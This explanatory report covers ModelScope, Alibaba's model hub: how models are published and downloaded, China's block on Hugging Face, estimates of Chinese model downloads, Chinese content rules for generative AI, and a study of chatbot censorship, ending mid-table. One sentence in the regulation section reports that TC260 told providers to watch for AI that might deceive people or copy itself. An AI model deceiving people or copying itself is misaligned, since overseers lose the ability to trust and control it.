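# ModelScope: Alibaba's model hub and the distribution of Chinese open-weight AI

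## What ModelScope is and why China has its own model hub

ModelScope (魔搭社区 in Chinese) is a website where developers publish and download artificial intelligence models. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing group, opened it in November 2022 and still runs it. The site carries Alibaba's own Qwen models alongside models from other Chinese developers and many individuals. Developers outside China mostly use Hugging Face, an American site, for the same purpose, but people in mainland China have had no ordinary access to it since 2023. People disagree about how much of the traffic in Chinese models passes through ModelScope, what China's content rules control there, and whether a second large hub makes released models harder to control.

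### Weights, open-weight models and hubs

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives good answers, so they hold what it has learned. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model without asking anyone. Some companies keep the file on their own machines and let customers send requests over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Alibaba and the Chinese press usually call such models "open source".

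The files can be enormous. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba presented in August 2026, has 2.4 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte per parameter, the download is about 2.4 terabytes. Somebody has to store files like this, keep the versions separate, state the terms of use and deliver the data at a reasonable speed.

Hugging Face, a New York company, runs the largest model hub, with over three million models in September 2026. Guancha (观察者网), in *中国正在赢模型，美国仍掌握“货架”* (2026), a commentary on China's place in the AI trade, likens it to GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers keep their code, and argues that calling it "a site for downloading models" understates what it does. Someone building an application may compare dozens of models, look for data to test them on, download the weights, compress them to fit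 cheaper hardware or train them further, and then choose software to run the result. Hugging Face helps with nearly every step. Developers who alter a model often upload the result, called a derivative model, to the hub under a new name.

### The launch

Alibaba Cloud, Alibaba's cloud computing arm, announced ModelScope on 3 November 2022 at the Apsara Conference, its yearly event in Hangzhou. The first models came from DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research institute, which had built over 300 models for images, language and sound in the previous five years. Alibaba Cloud (2022) itself rated more than 150 models on the site as the best in the world at their tasks. The featured models included Tongyi, a five-billion-parameter model that turned text into pictures, and OFA, a six-billion-parameter model that captioned images and answered questions about them. Qwen3.8-Max is 400 times the size of OFA.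 Independent developers had added a few dozen other models to the site.

Zhou Jingren, a vice-president of DAMO, explained the reasons for ModelScope to Alizila, Alibaba's news site. AI research needs computing power, data and a good algorithm, Zhou said, and many small companies and research institutes have none of these. With ModelScope, they could start from an existing model and adapt it. The ModelScope site was in Chinese only.

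Some accounts name the China Computer Federation, the professional society of the country's computer scientists, as a co-founder. Alibaba Cloud did not mention the federation in its launch announcement, and neither did Zhou in the interview. Later descriptions credit Alibaba alone. CCPIT Nanjing's *Nanjing Hosts AI Talent Summit 2026 and ModelScope Developer Conference* (2026) attributes the launch to DAMO Academy, and Xinhua, the state news agency, names Alibaba as both founder and operator in *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit highlights China's open-source AI push* (2026). The federation may still have had some part in 2022, perhaps as a sponsor, but this evidence doesn't support the idea that it helps run the site.

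The first known complaint about access to Hugging Face came six months after ModelScope launched, so ModelScope did not begin as a substitute for a blocked site. Alibaba had its own reason to build it, and the block later gave China another reason to have its own hub.

### How a model gets onto the hub and off it again

Publishing starts with an account. The developer registers, copies an access token (in effect a password for programs) from the site and logs in with it. The model then gets a repository, a folder on the site that keeps a history of changes, with an address of the form owner/name. SWIFT's *HubApi*, the reference documentation for an earlier version of ModelScope's fine-tuning toolkit, lists the choices open to the developer at this point:

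- **Visibility:** private or public, with public as the default.
- **Licence:** the legal terms on which others may use the model. The function fills in Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use, unless the developer enters another.
- **Base model:** the model from which the new one descends. The developer may leave this blank.

A developer in a hurry who accepts these defaults publishes a model publicly under the Apache license without having decided to do either. If the maker of a derivative model skips the last field, the model has no record there of its parent.

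One command then uploads a folder from the developer's disk, creating the repository if necessary and storing the files with a note on what changed. The command fails if a configuration file is missing. SWIFT's *Push Model* explains that developers can skip this step by adding a few parameters to the training command, which make the toolkit send the trained weights and settings to the hub automatically. Another command deletes a model.

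The developer writes a model card, a text file that tells people who find the repository what is in it. OpenCSG's *模型卡片*, a guide from another Chinese hub, lists the usual contents: what the model does, how to run it, what it was trained on, how it scored in tests and where it is likely to fail. A short block at the top gives the licence and tags in a format that software can read. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends a separate repository for each set of weights.

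Downloading is easier still, because most models on the site are public and anyone can fetch them without an account, according to ModelScope's page on Hugging Face. A developer can use the website, the version-control program git or ModelScope's own software library. With the library, the developer writes a line of code that names a task and a model. The library then finds the repository, downloads the files, saves a copy on the local disk and loads the model. According to the notes for the library's July release (ModelScope, 2026), running a model takes as few as three lines of code, and training it further takes as few as ten. The developer keeps the local copy even if the owner later deletes the repository.

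Often a developer's software selects the hub automatically. Xinference, a tool for running models on one's own machines, downloads from Hugging Face by default but switches to ModelScope when it detects that the system language is Simplified Chinese, according to Xinference's *Download Sources*. Users can also switch by hand or direct the program to a mirror of Hugging Face, a site that keeps copies of the same files. Because the automatic rule depends on language rather than location, a Chinese-language laptop in Singapore will download from ModelScope, while an English-language one in Shanghai will try Hugging Face and probably fail. Other tools support both hubs. The model list in *支持的模型和数据集*, part of the documentation for the current fine-tuning toolkit, ms-swift, has separate columns for ModelScope and Hugging Face addresses.

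Alibaba has built other services around this core. Visitors can try many models in the browser or open a hosted notebook, a ready-made programming environment with processors in the cloud. They can also find toolkits and datasets for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Alibaba has more recently added services that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting a model to outside tools such as a map or a database, so that it can look things up or carry out a task. Wang (2026), in *China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem Fuels Global Innovation*, counted over 5,500 of these MCP services on ModelScope in November 2026, along with more than 120,000 models and nearly 23,000 applications, about 95% of them by individual developers. ModelScope also has a physical workspace in Hangzhou, where Xinhua found 249 solo entrepreneurs.

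### Free models and paid computing

Alibaba Cloud calls the idea behind ModelScope "Model-as-a-Service", a term the company coined, according to Utley and Yu (2024) on Alibaba's own site. Cloud companies already rent storage and processing power to customers who would rather not buy machines. Model-as-a-Service extends this arrangement to AI models that customers can use immediately.

A model may be free to download, but running or fine-tuning it uses processor time, which Alibaba Cloud can charge for. Zhou said openly in 2022 that developers could adapt models from ModelScope and run them online on Alibaba Cloud's computing power. They could also take them to another cloud or to their own machines, so Alibaba earns from a free model only if its own cloud is the convenient place to run it. A hub that puts a cloud environment one click from the model does much to make it convenient.

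Qwen3.8-Max is a recent case. Zhang reported that Alibaba promised to publish the weights a week after launch and was already selling access to the model, charging customers in China 12 yuan ($1.70) per million input tokens and 36 yuan per million output tokens. (A token is a fragment of text, often a short word.) Once the weights are out, anyone may run the model, including Alibaba's competitors. But few organisations own the hardware to run a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, so the others will have to pay somebody who does.

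A model hub is harder to fund without a cloud business behind it. *英伟达129亿美元收购Hugging Face，开源社区难逃巨头收购？* (Zheng [郑], 2026) describes the usual business model as a free community that draws users and a paid subscription for extras. By August 2026, Hugging Face had annual revenue of about $150 million but no reported profit, and GitHub had not made steady profits before Microsoft bought it. Alibaba can afford to run ModelScope at a loss if enough of its users become cloud customers, though it is hard to judge from outside how many do.

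The commercial motive better explains why Alibaba designed the site to run models on its own cloud than the idealistic one given by its chairman, Joe Tsai, though he may well be sincere. At a conference in November 2026, Tsai said that "AI can only become universal via open source" and that Chinese companies had converged on open source because they looked beyond self-interest.

### The blocking of Hugging Face

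Hugging Face had been trying to attract Chinese developers. It opened an account on the messaging service WeChat in November 2022, started a Chinese-language blog in April 2023 and appointed a head for China. On 8 May 2023, a user of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, reported being unable to open huggingface.co. Access returned shortly afterwards, but it failed again by 12 September and was not restored.

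Most of what is known about those months comes from *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by an anonymous contributor, L-Squared. L-Squared followed a Beijing engineer who posted as Johnson7788. The engineer contacted Hugging Face, ran network tests and concluded on 19 September that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had blocked the site. The engineer called and emailed one government office after another but got no explanation. In mid-October the engineer's answer on Zhihu, by then the most popular in the thread, was also blocked.

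On 20 October, Hugging Face confirmed to Matsakis (2023) that it had "regrettable accessibility issues" in China and added that "there's not much we can do against government regulations for now" (*Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China*).

The authorities gave no public reason, so the motive has to be inferred. L-Squared and Matsakis pointed to the rules on generative AI that had taken effect on 15 August, since Hugging Face let anyone try models that no Chinese regulator had examined. The timing fits the September cut-off well but the May interruption less well, because the rules were not yet in force in May. L-Squared also suggested a secondary aim of nudging developers towards Chinese platforms. The same rules encouraged domestic AI infrastructure, and the government had awarded a contract for a domestic code repository in 2020. This shows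 that officials wanted such platforms, but not that they blocked Hugging Face to promote them.

The block has never been complete. Researchers at companies and universities tend to have lawful access to a VPN, software that routes traffic around it, so it fell hardest on individual programmers and beginners. There is little good evidence on whether it is still in place. An undated thread on Hugging Face's own forum, *Hf.space has been blocked in China*, treats the main site as still blocked and reports that hf.space, the address of its hosted demos, has recently become unreachable too. Voidly, a service that tests websites country by country, has a page titled *Is Hugging Face blocked in China?*, but at the end of November 2026 it had paused its tests and showed no verdict. The block probably still stands, though a new public measurement would be better evidence than any of these reports.

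A Chinese company that releases a model today will almost certainly put it on ModelScope, even if it competes directly with Alibaba, according to Guancha. In 2023 ModelScope looked like a poor replacement for Hugging Face. It had just over 1,000 models at the end of July, against more than 200,000 on Hugging Face, and L-Squared doubted that it could catch up. Chinese companies seemed reluctant to publish on a hub that a competitor owned, and Hugging Face did not belong to a technology giant.

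The contrast in ownership is also fading. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the American chip maker, announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the hub would stay open and would not require Nvidia hardware. TMTPost (钛媒体) reported in *英伟达129亿美元买下Hugging Face，开源社区终究逃不过委身巨头的宿命？* (2026) that when news of the deal leaked in August, the Chinese developer platform OSCHINA argued that relying completely on a single foreign platform was a supply risk for Chinese AI. OSCHINA runs a rival hub and is preparing a stock market listing, so it has an interest in making this argument. The long interruption that Chinese developers have already experienced appears to have been caused by their own government.

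In 2024, Alibaba presented an English-language version of ModelScope at CVPR, a large computer vision conference, with over 5,000 models and more than 1,500 Chinese-language datasets. Foreign developers can therefore get Chinese models directly from a Chinese site. According to Guancha, Chinese companies that want an audience abroad still publish on GitHub and Hugging Face as well.

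## How much of the distribution of Chinese models runs through ModelScope

Alibaba presents ModelScope as a global hub. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026, Joe Tsai said the site serves more than 33 million developers from 239 countries and regions. Xinhua reported that figure alongside a count of over 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide. If both figures are right, a large part of the global distribution of Chinese models runs through a Chinese site that has more users than Hugging Face.

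Guancha takes a different view, arguing in a September commentary that China is winning on models while the United States still holds the "shelf", where developers find, compare and choose them. The shelf becomes more valuable as models multiply, just as search engines did when web pages multiplied. It is also hard to copy, because good models attract developers, who attract more model makers, and toolmakers and cloud companies then build for the hub everyone already uses.

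Guancha accepts that ModelScope is big but argues that China lacks a hub that developers around the world use by default. It cites how Chinese organisations release their models. The AI company Zhipu put GLM-5.2 on both Hugging Face and ModelScope, and the China Meteorological Administration released its Fenghe model on those two hubs and GitHub. When Tencent released a model in late August, it used Hugging Face as one of its channels to developers abroad. These organisations would have less reason to use Hugging Face if ModelScope alone reached a world audience. However, posting a second copy takes little effort, and these examples don't show how many people download each copy.

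### Users and models

ModelScope's reported user numbers have risen fast. Alibaba Cloud (2023) announced over 1 million active users five months after the launch, along with 16 million downloads. China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025) gave 16 million users for the middle of 2025. The March 2026 figures come from ModelScope's own report for the Wuzhen conference's think-tank programme, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem*. (That report also names a committee of the China Computer Federation as co-founder of the site, so the claim has ModelScope's own backing.)

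| Date | Users | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | over 1 million | 800 | Alibaba Cloud |
| June 2025 | 16 million | over 70,000 | China Daily |
| March 2026 | over 25 million | over 170,000 | Dai and colleagues |
| November 2026 | over 33 million | over 120,000 | Wang |

Totals of 2 million for July 2023 and 5 million for the English launch in 2024 also circulate, but they are less well documented.

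The number of models falls by 50,000 in the last row. Between June 2025 and March 2026 the hub gained 2,500 to 2,900 models a week. That rate is plausible, since *魔搭社区模型速递(7.20-7.26)*, a weekly ModelScope digest from July 2025, lists 1,698 models and another from the same month lists 2,662. At that pace the site would have had about 250,000 models by November. Wang doesn't explain the drop. Perhaps Alibaba deleted many models or adopted a stricter definition, or somebody at the conference used an old number.

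Hugging Face has more than 18 million developers and 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). In its November figures, ModelScope reports nearly twice as many people but only about 4% as many models. Hugging Face therefore has one model for every six developers, while ModelScope has one for every 275 people, or one for every 147 using its higher model count from March.

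The gap suggests that most people register on ModelScope to use its resources rather than to publish their own. Free computing is one reason to register, as the site has given away over 100 million hours of processor time. Dai and colleagues surveyed the site's users and kept about 10,000 responses. Only half of the respondents had technical jobs, and the largest single group, at 37%, worked on the business side of AI.

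The figure of "239 countries and regions" is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a single account in each place would be enough to produce it. The list must include dependent territories, since the United Nations has only 193 members, and Tsai gave no breakdown by country. As an example of success abroad, Dai and colleagues cite fine-tuned image models from the hub that had over 100,000 downloads and uses in overseas markets, but that is a very small number for a site with 25 million users.

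Xinhua's article gives Tsai's figure of 33 million ModelScope users, but a few lines later it puts the users of China's "national-level AI open-source communities" at just over 11 million. If ModelScope were one of these communities, it would have three times as many users as the whole group. Xinhua doesn't define the term. It may cover only platforms with some official status, which would exclude ModelScope, or the 11 million may count active users while the 33 million counts every account ever opened. Without published definitions, neither number can be used as a count of people who regularly download models from a Chinese hub.

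### A rough estimate for Qwen

Downloads are a more direct measure, and Qwen is the only model family with enough published numbers to attempt an estimate. In mid-August 2026, Alibaba said Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads. Hugging Face had just reported 2.045 billion Qwen downloads on its own site in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's.

TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* took the difference between Alibaba's and Hugging Face's download totals as a sign of exaggeration. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a republished China Daily article, explains instead that Alibaba's total is cumulative and covers all platforms, including ModelScope, while Hugging Face's covers one site and one year. Zhang Weilan (2026), in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top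 spot*, added to the confusion by crediting the 3 billion figure to Hugging Face's report, when it came from an Alibaba email.

Subtracting one number from the other leaves 955 million, but that can't all be ModelScope's, because it includes Qwen downloads from Hugging Face before 2026. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of open language models, counted 942.1 million Qwen downloads on Hugging Face up to the start of March 2026, including 153.6 million in February. January's total was probably between December's 87.5 million and the February figure. Subtracting both months leaves roughly 635 to 700 million downloads before 2026.

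| Qwen downloads to mid-August 2026 | Millions |
|---|---|
| Alibaba's total for all platforms | 3,000 |
| Hugging Face in 2026 | 2,045 |
| Remainder | 955 |
| Hugging Face before 2026 | 635–700 |
| Left for ModelScope and all other sites | 255–320 |

On these numbers, ModelScope and every other site together account for about a tenth of Qwen's downloads.

 

That share is very uncertain, because the two sources count different things. Lambert and Brand's figures for early 2026 come to between 120 and 155 million Qwen downloads a month, while Hugging Face's total averages over 270 million. A surge in downloads after February may explain some of the gap, but Lambert and Brand also leave out whole classes of model, such as those that turn text into numbers for search engines. If Hugging Face's broader count was also 36% to 50% higher than theirs before 2026, no downloads would be left to attribute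 to ModelScope. ModelScope's share could also be larger, because "over 3 billion" is a minimum, and another 200 million downloads would nearly double its possible share. It is also not known whether Alibaba counts a download on ModelScope the way Hugging Face does.

Sources also disagree about what period the 3 billion downloads cover. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, wrote that Qwen reached that number "in the past six months". If so, the total excludes downloads from earlier years, and between 1.1 and 1.4 billion downloads, around two-fifths of the total, must have happened outside Hugging Face.

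Later figures support reading the 3 billion as a cumulative total. In November Xinhua put Qwen's cumulative downloads at over 4 billion. If Qwen had gained 3 billion in the six months to August, on top of the roughly 850 million it already had on Hugging Face, it would have been near 4 billion in August and then almost stopped growing. A rise from 3 to 4 billion in under three months is more plausible. That is about 375 million a month, roughly 100 million more than Qwen's average on Hugging Face earlier in the year. Up to a quarter of recent downloads would then have come from other platforms, or less if Hugging Face downloads kept growing.

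Counts of derivative models offer a separate check, because automated software inflates them less. Guancha reported over 34,000 Qwen derivatives on ModelScope in March 2026. In the same month Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 on its site, which gives ModelScope 23% of the two hubs' total. Some derivatives are on both hubs, and others have no recorded parent because the uploader left the field blank. Hugging Face's number rises above 200,000 if it includes every model tagged "Qwen". A similarly broad definition might explain why Alibaba claimed over 300,000 derivatives in August when Hugging Face counted 151,448.

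For Qwen, then, a tenth to a quarter is a reasonable guess for everything outside Hugging Face, and the true share could be lower.

### What the studies of Hugging Face measure

Most research on the spread of Chinese models uses Hugging Face's data. Lambert and Brand follow about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT, and assign each to the country where its developer is headquartered. They obtained download histories from Hugging Face for November 2023 to July 2025, removed abnormal spikes, and have since recorded the public totals daily with their own software. Any request for a model's files counts as a download, whether from a person or a program.

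By this measure, Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, against 723 million for American models. Qwen alone accounted for about four-fifths of the Chinese total, mostly through small models that run on cheap hardware. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as all the models from six competing developers combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia. Small models are also the ones programmers use in automated tests, which may download the same file repeatedly.

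Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, tried to remove this kind of repetition. Several of them work at Hugging Face, and they used its internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models. For their main comparisons they also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because old software keeps downloading models that nobody really uses. For instance, one popular program for running models downloads a small Meta model every time its developers test their code.

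With these filters, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, just ahead of American developers' 15.8%. Most of the other downloads were of models from individuals and online communities. Many of them repackage other people's models, including Chinese ones, so the 17.1% understates the share of downloads that were Chinese in origin.

China's share of Hugging Face downloads depends heavily on how it is measured. It is 17.1% in Longpre and colleagues' comparison, 41% in Hugging Face's review of the past year and 56% in Lambert and Brand's cumulative count of major language models. The periods and the sets of models differ, so all three can be correct. The filtered total for all 851,000 models over five years, 2.2 billion downloads, is barely larger than Hugging Face's count for Qwen alone in part of 2026. Growth explains some of this, and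 repeat requests probably explain much more.

Neither study measures ModelScope. Lambert and Brand say their data omit it, but argue that the broad trends hold because other usage data agree with Hugging Face's. Their main check is OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to models hosted by various companies. Chinese models' share of the text processed by open models there rose above 70%. This is decent evidence about developers who can choose freely among foreign services, but much weaker evidence about mainland China, where many people can't open Hugging Face.

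Adding ModelScope's downloads would very likely raise the Chinese share, so the finding that Chinese models lead probably holds. The missing data matter more for other questions, such as which models Chinese developers prefer and how many of those developers use American models. Either hub also records only one download when a company downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers.

### Rival developers on ModelScope

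The reluctance of Alibaba's competitors to publish on its hub, which observers noticed in 2023, had largely gone by 2025. ModelScope's weekly digests from that year show how many had come round:

- **DeepSeek:** V3-0324 in March and R1-0528 in late spring.
- **Tencent:** the language model Hunyuan-A13B and HunyuanWorld-1, which generates 3D scenes.
- **Baidu and Zhipu:** the ERNIE 4.5 series and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, both in one July digest.
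- **Moonshot:** Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters.
- **ByteDance, Xiaomi and Kuaishou:** BAGEL, MiMo-VL and KAT-V1-40B.

Dai and colleagues report over 1,000 contributing organisations. The digests also feature foreign models, including Google's Gemma 3n, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning and Hugging Face's own SmolLM3. A listing doesn't prove that the foreign company uploaded the files, since open licences generally let others post copies.

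These companies also publish on Hugging Face. Hugging Face found that Baidu went from no releases there in 2024 to over 100 in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent each released eight to nine times as many as before. In the survey by Dai and colleagues, 44% of respondents gave the network environment as a reason for choosing Chinese open-source communities, presumably meaning a fast, unblocked connection. The network therefore still seems to matter to a large minority, although the survey's organisers concluded that domestic hubs are no longer a second-best option forced on people by network limits.

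ModelScope is therefore probably the main public source of Chinese models in mainland China and a minor one elsewhere. Nobody has published a measurement of the mainland market, so the claim about the mainland rests on China's block on Hugging Face and on software that selects ModelScope for Chinese-language users. Some mainland users instead download models from Hugging Face mirrors, from smaller Chinese hubs, or from Hugging Face itself through a VPN.

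### Data that would settle the question

Alibaba could answer most of this by publishing monthly downloads for each model on ModelScope, split by country and counted under Longpre and colleagues' rule of one per user per day. Hugging Face would need to release the same data for the same months. If most of ModelScope's traffic came from mainland China, that would support Guancha's account, while a large foreign share spread over many countries would support Tsai's.

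ModelScope's user figures need a definition of "user" and a count of people active in a given month. Without Alibaba's help, outsiders could record ModelScope's public download totals every day, as Lambert and Brand do for Hugging Face. But those totals would not show where a download came from or whether a person or an automated test made it. Only Alibaba's own logs can show that.

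## What Chinese content rules require of ModelScope and its models

A Chinese company, Alibaba, runs ModelScope, so the Chinese government can give it orders. On one view, this gives the government a way to control which models circulate in the country. With Hugging Face blocked, many mainland developers depend on domestic hubs, and ModelScope is probably the largest. An official who wants a model removed from it has to persuade only Alibaba, which has reason to comply because it has a lot of other business to protect. The official may not need a published rule, since the government has not publicly explained the Hugging Face block.

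The opposing view is that developers may upload nearly anything, and the state steps in once somebody offers the model to the public. This view is based on the wording of the rules, which regulate generative AI mainly as a service, such as a chatbot, and barely mention weight files. ModelScope's catalogue fits this view well, because it has grown too fast for a regulator to examine each model and includes models from Google and Microsoft that almost certainly never went through a Chinese filing.

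### The rules for generative AI services

The main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. In autumn 2023, L-Squared explained that it covers models a company offers to the public but not those offered only to business users. Service providers must keep what their models produce within China's existing limits on online speech. Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China.

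In February 2024, TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, set out the details in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. The document defines a provider as any organisation or person offering a generative AI service through an interactive page or a programming interface. Storing a weight file in a repository is not such a service, because the file generates nothing. But ModelScope also lets visitors try many models in the browser, and a page where anyone can type a question and get an answer looks very much like the interactive page in the definition. ModelScope may well be a provider of those demos, perhaps jointly with the developers who set them up.

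Two clauses in the 2024 requirements gave companies a reason to prefer a domestic model hub. The first required a provider that built its service on someone else's foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others can adapt) to choose one already on file with the authorities. Anyone could still upload an unfiled model, but a company that followed the requirements could not turn it into a public chatbot in China. L-Squared, who read the clause in draft, pointed out that nearly all the models on Hugging Face were unfiled. The second clause barred providers from training on information that China blocks, which by then included Hugging Face's datasets.

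Neither clause appears in the main requirements of the national standard that followed, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. Under the standard, providers should still tell users which foundation model they rely on. Dropping the clause on filed models looks like a concession to the many companies that build on downloaded weights. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, two large publishers of open-weight models, helped draft the standard. Regulators can still ask about the base model when a company files its own service, so the change doesn't necessarily mean they accept any base model. The standard is formally a recommendation, but its stated purposes include supporting the filing process, so a company that wants approval has good reason to comply.

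The standard affects the weights behind a service. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be free of 31 listed risks, and the answers are tested before any filtering. A company therefore can't make a failing model compliant by adding a strict filter.

Eight of the 31 risks come under "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power and harm to the national image. Another nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The standard's reference methods call for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly, as well as 500 questions that the model must refuse and 500 that it must answer. Some of the questions it must answer are about China's political system and history, so a model that declines to discuss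 China would fail that set.

The list of 31 risks covers little of what most concerns AI safety researchers. In 2024 TC260 told providers to watch for AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and for people using AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. The list doesn't mention malware or weapons, though some of its broader entries, such as endangering national security, could cover them.

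The standard also has rules for models that run on a phone or another device. Users must activate the service through official channels, and the device must screen output for keywords and keep safety logs. These rules depend on a provider staying involved after delivery. Someone who downloads weights from ModelScope to a laptop has no activation step, filter or log unless they add one.

Separate labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies that offer generative services must put a visible notice on much of their output and a hidden mark in the file data. Platforms where people share generated content must check for the hidden mark and warn viewers, and app stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content. Uploading model weights requires no label because they are not generated content, but sample pictures on a model's page may need one. ModelScope also hosts applications,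 and it is unclear whether that makes it an app store under these rules.

### The duties of a host

Chinese websites that host other people's material have older and broader duties. Under the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, a network operator that discovers banned information among its users' posts must stop it from spreading, delete it, keep a record and report it to the authorities. Operators must also obtain the real identity of people who publish. Content rules from 2020 list 11 kinds of illegal information and nine kinds that are merely "unhealthy". These laws apply to ModelScope as a host, whether or not it offers a generative service. Uploaders are also barred from publishing illegal information.

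The duties clearly apply to the parts of a repository that people can read or view, such as model cards, datasets and sample images. Weights are harder to classify because nobody can search them for a forbidden sentence. Yet a model can memorise passages from its training data and repeat them when prompted, or combine facts about a person that no single document contained. A regulator could argue that a model tuned to write banned slogans already contains banned information, while the developer could answer that the slogans don't exist until somebody runs the model. Legislators wrote these duties with posts and web pages in mind, so there is room for both arguments.

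If the state uses law to control ModelScope's catalogue, it probably relies on these general duties, because the rules on generative AI provide much less legal basis for such control.

### A modified Qwen model, from upload to chatbot

Suppose a developer in Chengdu fine-tunes a Qwen model on Chinese legal texts and uploads the result to ModelScope. The developer has the same duties as anyone who publishes online in China, including giving a real identity and keeping banned material out of the model card, and must also follow the original model's licence. They don't need to file anything, because they aren't offering a service. ModelScope takes on a host's duties for the new repository. If the developer or ModelScope opens a public demo of the model, the rules for services probably apply to it.

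An engineer in Wuhan then downloads the model and runs it on a computer at work. As long as only the engineer and their colleagues use it, the Interim Measures impose no duty on anyone.

Most of the duties begin at the next step, when a company in Shenzhen puts the same model behind a public chatbot. The company must assess and file the service if it could influence public opinion, which a general chatbot plausibly could. It must also test the model's raw answers, label output, handle complaints, employ people to monitor quality, and suspend users who keep entering banned text. In 2024 TC260 set the limit for suspension at three times in a row or five times in a day, but the 2025 standard lets the company set and announce its own limit.

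The Shenzhen company is now responsible for a model it didn't make. The standard calls for records of where the training data came from, and excludes any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy. The company can't produce such records for data that Alibaba collected. The old clause on filed foundation models offered a way around this requirement, since the authorities would already have examined the base model, but it didn't mention modified versions. If the Chengdu developer left the "base model" field blank on ModelScope, the company might not even know that its chatbot is based on Qwen.

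Some developers use their licences to make users responsible for compliance. vivo's *MODEL LICENSE*, which the Chinese phone maker posted on Hugging Face, forbids anyone to use its model where the law requires a review or filing that they haven't completed. vivo disclaims responsibility for what the model generates and reserves the right to withdraw it without notice, though that would not affect copies people have already downloaded.

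Some evidence suggests that the authorities also concentrate on public services. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues) mentions two websites that were reportedly ordered to close for offering generative AI without meeting the legal requirements. Two cases are very few, but neither site appears to have been a model hub. The paper also gives a figure of 188 government-approved providers of language models as of 2024. ModelScope's English version had over 5,000 models that year, so it seems unlikely that each had an approved service behind it.

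### ModelScope's terms and removals

ModelScope's user agreement is hard to find through web searches. It could show whether the hub reviews models before publication, how it checks identities and what an uploader can do about a removal. Without the agreement, any assumption about these practices, including that they are strict, would be a guess.

The closest available document is Alibaba's *Usage Policy*, which covers the company's AI platforms, programming interfaces and open-source models but doesn't mention ModelScope by name. It prohibits a range of content and conduct, including child abuse material, the promotion of terrorism, fraud, disinformation and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Alibaba says it enforces the policy with automated systems, human reviewers and user reports. Violations can lead to warnings, content removal, account restrictions or legal action.

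Unlike the national standard, the policy does not list forbidden political subjects, but it requires users to obey applicable laws, which for users in China would include the limits on political speech. Alibaba also applies the policy to people who use its open-source models, but it has no obvious way to monitor a model on someone else's computer.

Even a complete set of terms wouldn't show which models ModelScope has removed, or at whose request. The removal of a politically awkward model also wouldn't prove that an official had ordered it. Hugging Face has removed models that imitated Xi Jinping's singing, but a hub might remove such a model because it copies a real person's voice, because its subject is a head of state, or because somebody complained. Alibaba has more to lose than Hugging Face by refusing a Chinese request, because its whole business is at stake, while Hugging Face could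 lose only what remains of its access to the Chinese market.

ModelScope could clear up much of this by publishing a log of removals that gives the reason for each and names any authority that asked for it. Outsiders could also record the catalogue every day and compare it with Hugging Face's. Chinese companies usually publish on both hubs, so a model that disappeared only from ModelScope would be worth asking about. One such case would mean little, because developers delete their own models for many reasons. If most of the missing models touched on political subjects, that would be good evidence for the first view.

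For now, the second view better describes the rules on generative AI. The first view may still be right about ModelScope, because the government's power over Alibaba doesn't depend on those rules.

### Filters and trained behaviour

Companies can control what people learn from a model by removing it from a catalogue, filtering the online service that runs it, or training it to avoid a subject. The filter runs on the company's servers, so developers who download the model don't get it. They do get the trained behaviour, whether they download from ModelScope or Hugging Face, because it is part of the weights.

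Ablove and colleagues studied the filters and presented their work at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 questions on potentially sensitive subjects, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, for 240 in all. From 9 to 16 March 2025, their software imitated a human user and typed the full set into each of five Chinese chatbots five times. They also decrypted the traffic between their browser and the companies' servers, so they could see text that a server had sent but the web page had hidden or deleted.

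The table gives the number of questions that each service blocked at least once.

| Service | Company | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | Baidu | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
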